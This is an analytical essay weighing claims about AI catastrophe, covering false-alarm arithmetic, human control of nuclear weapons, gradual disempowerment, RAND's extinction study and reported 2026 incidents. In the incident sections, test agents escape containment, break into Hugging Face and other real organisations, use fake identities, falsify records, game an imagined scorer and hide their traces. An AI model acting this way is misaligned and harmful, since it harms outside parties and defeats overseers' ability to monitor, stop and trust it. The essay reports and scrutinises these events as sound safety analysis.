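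Even a good warning system is usually wrong when it reports something very rare. To take invented numbers, suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, while a real attack comes on one night in 100,000. Over 100,000 nights, there will be one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so when an officer hears the alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 1 per cent.

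Petrov also knew that a real attack was unlikely to start with only a handful of missiles. If half of all false alarms show so few, but only one real attack in 50 would, the small number of missiles lowers the odds of a real attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,500, making it about 25 times less likely.

A computer can do this arithmetic faster than any officer if it has the right information. The Soviet system counted launches but could not account for how odd an attack with only five missiles would be. Its designers could have added a rule about small attacks, but the next false alarm might be odd in some other way. A learning system could not fill the gap from experience either because, as Wiener pointed out, it would have to train on war games. Petrov used knowledge that the system lacked, and he was willing to doubt its warning.

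Petrov's case can also make having a person in the chain look like a stronger safeguard than it is. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have wanted confirmation from other sources before any launch, so Petrov was probably not the only thing preventing a nuclear war. Petrov said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that he was never entirely sure about the alarm. Another officer might have passed it on as genuine.

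People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a habit known as automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists it among the main dangers of AI, even for those who regard AI as a normal technology, powerful but manageable like electricity. This complicates the best argument for using AI in warning systems, which is that a better program would have told sunlight from rockets and spared Petrov his decision. It probably would have, but if the program gave only one false alarm in 20 years, the officer on duty for that alarm would have good reason to believe it.

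### Where governments stand on human control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to having a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

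These are political statements, and inspectors cannot check whether anyone follows them. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. A president could make that decision personally after one program had classified radar signals as missiles and another had ranked his options. This would satisfy the agreement, but he would have very little of the independence from the machine that Petrov had. The American commitment of 2022 addresses this better because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

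Governments are further apart on conventional weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for more talks on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, which did not ban anything. Current American policy, set in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to release the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each target.

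The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review of military decision aids and systems close to nuclear weapons, along with records of what each system did and tests of how people actually perform alongside it. The Future of Life Institute funded that work, but testing how people perform is sensible whatever one thinks of the institute's other aims. Requiring a person to press the button achieves little if that person has two minutes and sees only the machine's summary. The operators of GTG-1002 approved hours of machine work in about two minutes, without the pressure of incoming missiles.

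### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a war, an attack or a sudden leap in what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs workers, who can leave, and customers with money to spend. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, officials and citizens who mostly obey the law without being watched. They think we underrate this dependence because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

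Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that relying on citizens for money and soldiers made states more responsive to them. Even dictatorships have to invest in schools if they want a modern economy. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later.

AI could weaken this dependence because it may replace human work of all kinds, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks. Competition would push companies to make the change, since a firm that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. An accountant also takes years to train and adds to an employer's payroll taxes, while a program can be copied quickly. Workers and companies may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which would make replacement easier.

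Wages make up about 60 per cent of US national income, a share that has barely changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If wages shrink, people lose influence both as workers and as customers.

A hypothetical budget shows how this could affect politics. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and 20 from taxes on AI companies. A strike that stops half of all paid work costs it 40 units, which would be hard to ignore. If the shares change to 10 and 90, the same strike costs it only 5. People still have the right to strike, but the government has much less financial reason to respond to their demands.

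Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar change in culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, so a movement that destroyed its own followers tended to die out. That limit would be weaker if AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves. Trouble in one area can also spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and persuading the public, which makes it harder to pass laws that protect workers.

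The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps on a state income, but no longer decide much about how the world runs. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food, because activities run by and for AI systems outbid them. This could end in extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 classification of such dangers, lists gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems together.

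Because no single system is at fault, most of the remedies in the classification concern how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

### Objections to the gradual route

New technology has destroyed jobs for two centuries and left most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that displaced workers could always move to tasks that machines could not do, and that AI may leave no such tasks. Their claim about AI is a forecast. The steady wage share is some evidence against it so far, but a simple model in the paper weakens that evidence. In the model, wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining workers more productive, and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. If the model is right, good wage figures don't show that workers are safe, and the theory is hard to test in advance. Other predictions of catastrophe have fairly been criticized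 for the same problem.

People might also protect themselves by owning shares in AI companies or voting for a generous tax-funded income, so that they can live well without wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen, but doubt that it would last once the state no longer needed its citizens. Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison, because their governments also depend less on taxing people's work. Many of them are autocracies. Norway is still a democracy, but it was already a stable one with strong institutions when it found oil. The comparison suggests that citizens are at risk when their government stops depending on them, but that the outcome also depends heavily on the institutions a country has at the time.

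Kulveit and colleagues have a harder time explaining who would buy what an economy without people produces than why workers would lose influence. If the owners of AI companies were the buyers, they would still have a great deal of influence, so power would be extremely concentrated but humanity as a whole would not be disempowered. For everyone to lose influence, AI systems would have to control large budgets themselves, which could happen without any machine wanting money. For example, an investment fund with instructions to grow could be run by software that reinvests every profit in more computing power. The fund would add to demand every year while its human owners stopped paying attention. But the owners could still sell the fund or change its instructions, unless the law or their own ignorance prevented them.

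*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment could bring down governments, cut the demand that pays for new data centres, or lead to laws against replacing workers, and any of these might stop the process halfway. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that countries and companies that hold back will lose to those that don't. Their argument is a good reason to expect one country's resistance to fail, but it is weaker if many countries are in trouble at once.

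The final step of the argument, from powerlessness to extinction, may also be wrong. In a very rich world, people who had lost all influence over the economy might still be cheap to feed. The argument for relative disempowerment is therefore considerably stronger than the argument for extinction, though permanent powerlessness would count as an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

Aligning each AI system with its user's wishes would not prevent any of this. A program that replaces an accountant may do exactly what her employer wants, and a program that replaces the employer may also do exactly what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

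### How much autonomy does each route need?

Misuse of AI in biology doesn't require autonomy. In the trial, people asked the models questions, read the answers and did the work themselves. A cyber attack like GTG-1002's needs an agent that can work for hours without supervision, but people can still choose the targets and approve each escalation. More autonomy would make misuse worse mainly by reducing the number of accomplices needed. A large attack used to require many people, any of whom might refuse or tell the police. An agent that does their jobs removes those chances to stop it.

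When people delegate a decision to a machine, the machine needs autonomy only at that one point, and it can be very simple. The Soviet warning computer had no will of its own, but it could have started a nuclear war in 1983 if its makers had connected it directly to the missiles. A system's intelligence matters less here than what people have connected it to and whether anyone has the time and information to overrule it.

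Gradual disempowerment can begin with tools, because a tool that lets one worker do the job of ten already weakens the other nine. Its later stages need far more autonomy than the other two routes do, because AI systems would be running companies, spending money and advising governments for years with little supervision. Even then, the systems could be pursuing goals people gave them.

Claim (b) is therefore false for catastrophe. These routes do not give it much support for extinction either, because the machine's lack of a will is not what stops them short of killing everyone. The best defence of the claim is that wars and engineered diseases were possible before AI, so only the risk AI adds should count against it. The evidence for that added risk is uneven. For biology, it consists of one inconclusive trial with old models and a set of company judgements that have become less confident.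 For nuclear weapons, it is a near miss that involved no AI, and for gradual disempowerment, it is an argument about incentives that wage figures do not yet support.

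## Are today's AI systems under human control?

Claim (c) assumes that present AI systems are tools under human control. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government each disclosed that AI agents being tested had attacked companies or people outside the tests. Sceptics and their opponents largely agree on what happened but disagree about whether people were in control, which depends on what control requires.

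Four tests separate its parts:

1. Did a person authorise the act, as well as the task it was meant to serve?
2. Did the people running the system notice in time to prevent or limit the harm?
3. Once people knew, could they stop it?
4. Did they then correct the cause, so that the same thing would not happen again?

The booking agent that moved a staff meeting fails the first test, because its user asked only for a dental appointment. If she sees the change that afternoon, moves the meeting back and stops the agent from editing other entries, it passes the other three. If she finds out only after her colleagues have waited for her, it also fails the second test. Full loss of control requires a lasting failure of the third test.

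### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an unreleased research model trained to work on a problem for a long time. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the most the models could do. It meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

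According to OpenAI's technical report, agents then reached the public internet on 8 July. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

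Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced three days later that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, though it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert pointed OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, and investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. Sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say the FBI already knew about the attack by the time OpenAI noticed it.

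OpenAI had missed earlier chances, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. Responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out a shared service, responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights over it. The responders took the service offline, made repairs and allowed the tests to restart on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by another route.

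OpenAI's staff saw misbehaviour weeks before the break-in and could have ended the tests at any point, but they didn't understand what they were seeing. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

How the attack ended is also only partly understood. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including some that had coordinated the attack. Outside investigators suspect that an external process killed them, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face then locked out the rest. Stopping an agent doesn't remove the access it leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys left by the first group and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's responders acted the next day, shutting down the tests and removing 22 administrator accounts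 that agents had created.

### What the agents were doing

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a message board nobody had meant them to have and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

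The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack, but most of them never found the message board. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

The board started when an agent concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could never give it the flag, and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task, but they held back from submitting it. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and assumed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail anyone who had obtained the flag without using the intended flaw.

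OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the computed flag would have earned full marks, but the agents spent days trying to fool the check they thought was there. Wijk and colleagues think the agents already had the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how cheating would be detected, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the tasks.

No person approved these steps, but agents often approved them for one another. One agent with a large budget of computing time sent out hundreds of assignments. When agents had little time left, others urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. The investigators used AI to help with the analysis. One of these systems partly excused an agent's deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code on the ground that the agent had approval from the board, even though no person had authorised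 it.

Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act. In this reasoning, agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but said they were joining because the research would be useful and they should help their peers. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records that the investigators found were small trials, and in their reasoning the agents always named the imagined scorer, never people, as the target of the deception.

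The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the report. They were unpaid, apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their findings on the scale of the attack are fairly secure, because they rest on message logs traced to individual agents, but their findings on the agents' motives are less so. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI detected the attack, so the public depends on the company, Hugging Face and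 the press for that information.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about a case before the July attack, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki. The company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on anyone, but the employees' accusation was about executives.

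### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude models had broken into the live systems of three real organisations.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model plays an attacker and must find a flag hidden on another machine. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside company that ran the exercises.

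In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in its reasoning each time that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package under a name it had seen in the fictional company's instructions. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

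The last case involved a newer research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the machine was unrelated to the exercise and stopped the attack without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic did not notice any of this while it was happening. The earliest break-ins dated from April, and the review found them on 24 July. Two of the organisations had not noticed either, and by the end of the month Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic did worse than OpenAI at noticing, although the harm was smaller. We can learn little from the incidents about whether people could have stopped the agents, because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

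### The Institute's 122 runs

At the end of July, tests went wrong at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 runs (8 per cent), an agent did something unsanctioned to real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

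The results differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), 1 of the 35 with Sol (3 per cent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. But the runs in which they occurred were not independent of one another. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

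That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The Institute found no real-world harm from the incidents it investigated, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

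The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was the best performance of the three on the tests of noticing and stopping the activity, even though the Institute had no monitor built to watch the agents as they worked.

Authorisation is harder to judge here. OpenAI, discussing the runs that involved its model, says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The Institute had given the agents internet access to download tools, but had not told them what else they could or couldn't do there. A human security tester would hardly need to be told not to trick strangers into running malicious code, but leaving that rule unstated is a weaker prohibition than stating it.

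### The case that people were in charge

Sceptics trace the whole chain of events back to people. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute built attack tests and ordered the agents to break into computers. They switched off the filters that would have blocked the work, then gave the agents internet access by mistake or on purpose, or set them tasks that nobody could complete. The agents did as they were told by whatever means they could find. When people noticed, they ended the tests, and the agents could not prevent it. On this view, the events show a serious safety problem, like a factory running a press with its guard removed, but not a loss of human control.

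Several people close to the events lean this way. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the Institute's report, wrote that it was the Institute, which ran the tests, "who accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model) and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Some commentators went further and suspected a publicity stunt, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

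The suspicion of a stunt is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hugging Face complained to law enforcement and Anthropic was unaware for three months. The rest of that interpretation explains a good deal. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If the agents had been looking for any excuse to roam, they should have discussed the solved tasks far more often.

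OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, without changing the model itself, and found that the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than a hundredfold. However, the company measured this itself and calls some of the experiments preliminary. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' credentials, some of them wrote that they would wait until access came back, which suggests that those agents were not determined to escape.

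### The case that control had failed

An order to attack one target does not authorize attacks on others. Nobody had named the security company, the software maintainer or Hugging Face as a target, and agents in ExploitGym were instructed to use one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Agents found their own targets, and in some cases went ahead after writing that what they were doing was wrong. The people nominally in charge learned of the attacks late or from someone else.

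Security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Such behavior does not require a hostile machine. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the Hugging Face attack as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside laboratories, as well as from people who misuse public models. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of agents "acting offensively without authorization".

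The facts hardest to reconcile with the sceptical reading come from May, before the cyber tests. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents that it could not open without the internet. Although nobody had ordered it to attack anything, it tried to break through a shared internal service to get online. Four days later, an agent that needed a file of protein data left a note for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents on other tasks then began to leave notes too.

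Training had made such behaviour more common. In another exercise, an agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time stamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and the training software rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that had produced the research model and found that unauthorised probing of the surroundings had increased as training went on. People had caused this behaviour through training, but nobody had decided to teach it. The example of the laboratory director with the broken filter illustrated the same distinction between causing a harm and controlling it.

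Some facts also fit poorly with this reading. If the agents had broken free in any deep sense, it is hard to see why they used that freedom to pursue a test score, or why nothing in the record suggests they tried to survive the end of the test. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, so the attack is much better evidence of overreach on an assigned task than of rebellion.

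### How much does misconfiguration explain?

Both sides agree that the tests contained mistakes, but the mistakes differed.

Anthropic's is the clearest. The connection should not have existed, and the instructions falsely stated that it didn't. A model that believes it is in a game has some reason to treat a stranger's server as part of the game. That explains why all three models attacked real systems and carried on at first, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. In two of the four runs, the model argued that the real company must be part of the exercise, a convenient conclusion that one would want an agent to check with somebody. Anthropic says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever it believed.

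The Institute gave the agent internet access intentionally. The mistake was in the instructions, which in a number of runs led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. This probably contributed to its use of forbidden methods, since agents seem more likely to use them when a task looks impossible. But the agent also used them in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

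The Hugging Face incident is the one that misconfiguration explains least. OpenAI had blocked internet access, but agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The unsolvable tasks gave them a motive, but ExploitGym had included those tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited at all.

Even if misconfigured tests explained everything, and the testers were to blame, that would be a poor reason to be confident about later users. People who use agents in ordinary businesses will also set impossible tasks, grant the wrong permissions and write instructions that are out of date. If control holds only while nobody makes such mistakes, it is not very strong.

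### Tests and ordinary use

Nearly all of this happened in laboratories with the safeguards off, which is the sceptics' best remaining point. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. OpenAI offers customers a system in which another model reviews risky actions before they happen. It ran records of the attack through this system and reports that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

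These claims come from interested parties, who tested the safeguards after the attacks and already knew the details. The claims are still plausible because the attacks were conspicuous. Most people who use AI ask a chatbot for text and decide what to do with it, so claim (c) is true for them.

There is evidence, though, that milder overreach is common. A week before its own incident, the Institute reported that every model it had tested on cyber tasks sometimes cheated, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or expressly forbidden action to reach the goal. According to Axios, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When the testers asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit it. METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions that users did not want,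 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the July attack was not unique, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, since nobody knows how many runs they were drawn from.

The distinction between tests and use is also less reassuring than it seems, because developers run their most capable models internally before anyone else has access, often without the filters they add for the public. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff could use it.

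### Did anyone correct the cause?

After the attack, OpenAI stopped all work with the research model, tightened its test environments and delayed other projects. It also promised to watch its agents' reasoning more closely. Anthropic and the Institute announced that they would monitor tests as they run and control internet access more tightly. These measures are meant to contain the agents. The evidence conflicts on whether the developers have also changed what the agents are inclined to do.

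OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope than its predecessor, Sol, and received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely to get round controls in simulated office work. In one of the company's comparisons, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Socket quotes those figures in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, but objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less favourable results from outside testers. Socket sells security software, so it has a reason to emphasise attacks.

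OpenAI's own safety report on Astra describes the results. According to Socket, Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software, trying to plant malicious code in programs that others would install. It also created fake identities, as Mythos 5 had done in the Institute's tests.

OpenAI's comparisons and these results can both be right, because Astra might overreach less often than Sol overall but still do so in situations the comparisons did not cover. OpenAI also acknowledges that models sometimes recognise a test, which limits what its results show and was also a problem in the blackmail experiments. The maintainers of the software that Astra attacked were not real, but if they had been, the attack could have harmed them even if Astra were safer on average.

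Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that only its newest model stopped by itself. But that is a single case, and the company warns against drawing conclusions from three different incidents. Events at OpenAI in early July better show how a correction can fail. Engineers closed the route they knew about and restarted the tests, and agents with the same tasks and tendencies found another route within about a day.

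The table applies the four tests to each incident, with the takeover of OpenAI's internal service as a case of its own.

| Incident (2026) | Did a person authorise the act? | Did the operators notice in time? | Could people stop it? | Did they correct the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal service, 26 June to 5 July | No | They had an alert on 27 June but let the run continue | Yes, by taking the service offline | No; agents were on the internet again on 8 July |
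| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | No; the instructions allowed only one method against a practice target | No; Hugging Face noticed first, and OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Yes, though many agents had already stopped for unknown reasons | Partly; OpenAI tightened containment, but tests of Astra conflict |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | Only attacks on fictional targets | No; a review found the break-ins on 24 July | Nobody tried during the attacks; one model stopped by itself | Anthropic is changing its tests and training; too early to tell |
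| Agents in the Institute's tests target real people, 25 to 28 July | No, but the instructions set no explicit limits on internet use | After three days, with no known harm | Yes, within an hour | The Institute is adding controls; the models' inclination remains |

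## Could today's AI wipe out humanity?

Claim (d) is that no present AI system could wipe out humanity. To do so, a system would have to kill 8.3 billion people, some of whom live in very remote places. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took login details and code, but nobody died. Claim (d) is about what a system is able to do, so it could be true even of a system that nobody controls.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, asked what an AI would physically have to do to kill everyone. This question is missing from much of the public argument.

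### The RAND study

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started out sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. One such scenario would refute this. They did not count the collapse of civilisation, since it leaves survivors. They also set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

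They looked at three dangers often called existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each. The table gives their answers, some taken from the extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Danger | Could it kill everyone? | Could AI bring that about? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all 12,000 or so warheads | They found no plausible way |
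| Engineered disease | Possibly, if something also killed the people in isolated communities | They could not say it was likely, but could not rule it out |
| Greenhouse gases | Carbon dioxide could not, but enough of certain far more potent gases could | Unclear |

Vermeer disputes the common belief, described in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (a CNN story from September 2026), that nuclear weapons are "capable of killing off all human life". He says there are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland, and that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. But a smaller disaster than that one might still be enough to wipe out humanity.

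Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move as far as the poles. But the three researchers called warming from more potent greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they couldn't say how AI would be instrumental in it.

So the study is less comforting than its hypothesis. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because it holds as long as some doubt remains about every scenario. Failing to refute it would therefore be weak evidence about how likely extinction is. Vermeer himself thinks that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it one day.

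### How many survivors would be enough?

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people would spare one person in 10,000:

8,300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 830,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 alive, the disease would have to kill 99.99994 per cent of humanity, sparing one person in 1.66 million. If it killed 99.99 per cent, about 830,000 people would survive, and an attacker would still have to find and kill about 825,000 of them.

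This arithmetic treats the survivors as one population, which they might not be. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and a village of 500 would most likely have none. Many survivors would go hungry or die of injuries a hospital could have treated, and some would never meet another living person. But a real epidemic would not spare people so evenly. An island that closed its harbour in time might keep its whole population, along with its boats, fields and midwife. The fate of such places matters more to the survival of the species than the average death rate does, which is why the RAND researchers thought an attacker would have to take further action against isolated communities.

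In Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh says it is a rule of biology that viruses which spread easily are typically less deadly. This is a tendency seen in natural viruses, and it has exceptions such as smallpox, though most people who caught smallpox survived.

The calculation of whether enough people would survive also assumes a single disaster. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon point out that a less deadly disease could still wipe out humanity if another catastrophe struck the survivors, and that a small population is more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Whether a few thousand survivors would be enough might therefore depend on what disasters followed.

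### The aim of extinction

The RAND researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the danger
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

In their view, an AI that failed to meet any one of these requirements would fail, so its chance of success is no higher than its chance of meeting the least likely one. If a current system had only a one-in-a-million chance of being able to keep going without people, its chance of meeting all four requirements could be no higher, however persuasive it was.

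The aim is the easiest part to supply, because a person can type it in. In April 2023 an anonymous user did this with ChaosGPT, an agent built on OpenAI's models. It searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter. Nothing in the incidents of 2026 suggests that an agent arrived at such an aim by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score, and Axios reports that experts generally agree Claude, Grok and ChatGPT are not plotting to end the world.

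Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, doesn't think an AI would have to aim to wipe out humanity in order to do it. He told CNN that escaped AIs might have some goal that they could pursue better with more computers, and no reason to preserve a habitat for people. By default, he said, they would then "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". Similarly, in Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine ordered to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper clip factories without any ill will.

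Walsh objects that the paper clip story wrongly equates intelligence with power. He says the factories would need planning permission, neighbours would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers, much as data centres already meet growing local resistance. This fairly describes the obstacles a present-day system would face. It is less convincing about a machine that ignores permits, and companies are still building plenty of data centres despite the protests. But Walsh is right that a system's goal, whether murderous or indifferent, has no effect until the system can act on the physical world.

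### Control of physical systems

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, points out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in on a USB drive that somebody had to carry inside. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the RAND researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. They warned that this could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI system gained unauthorised access.

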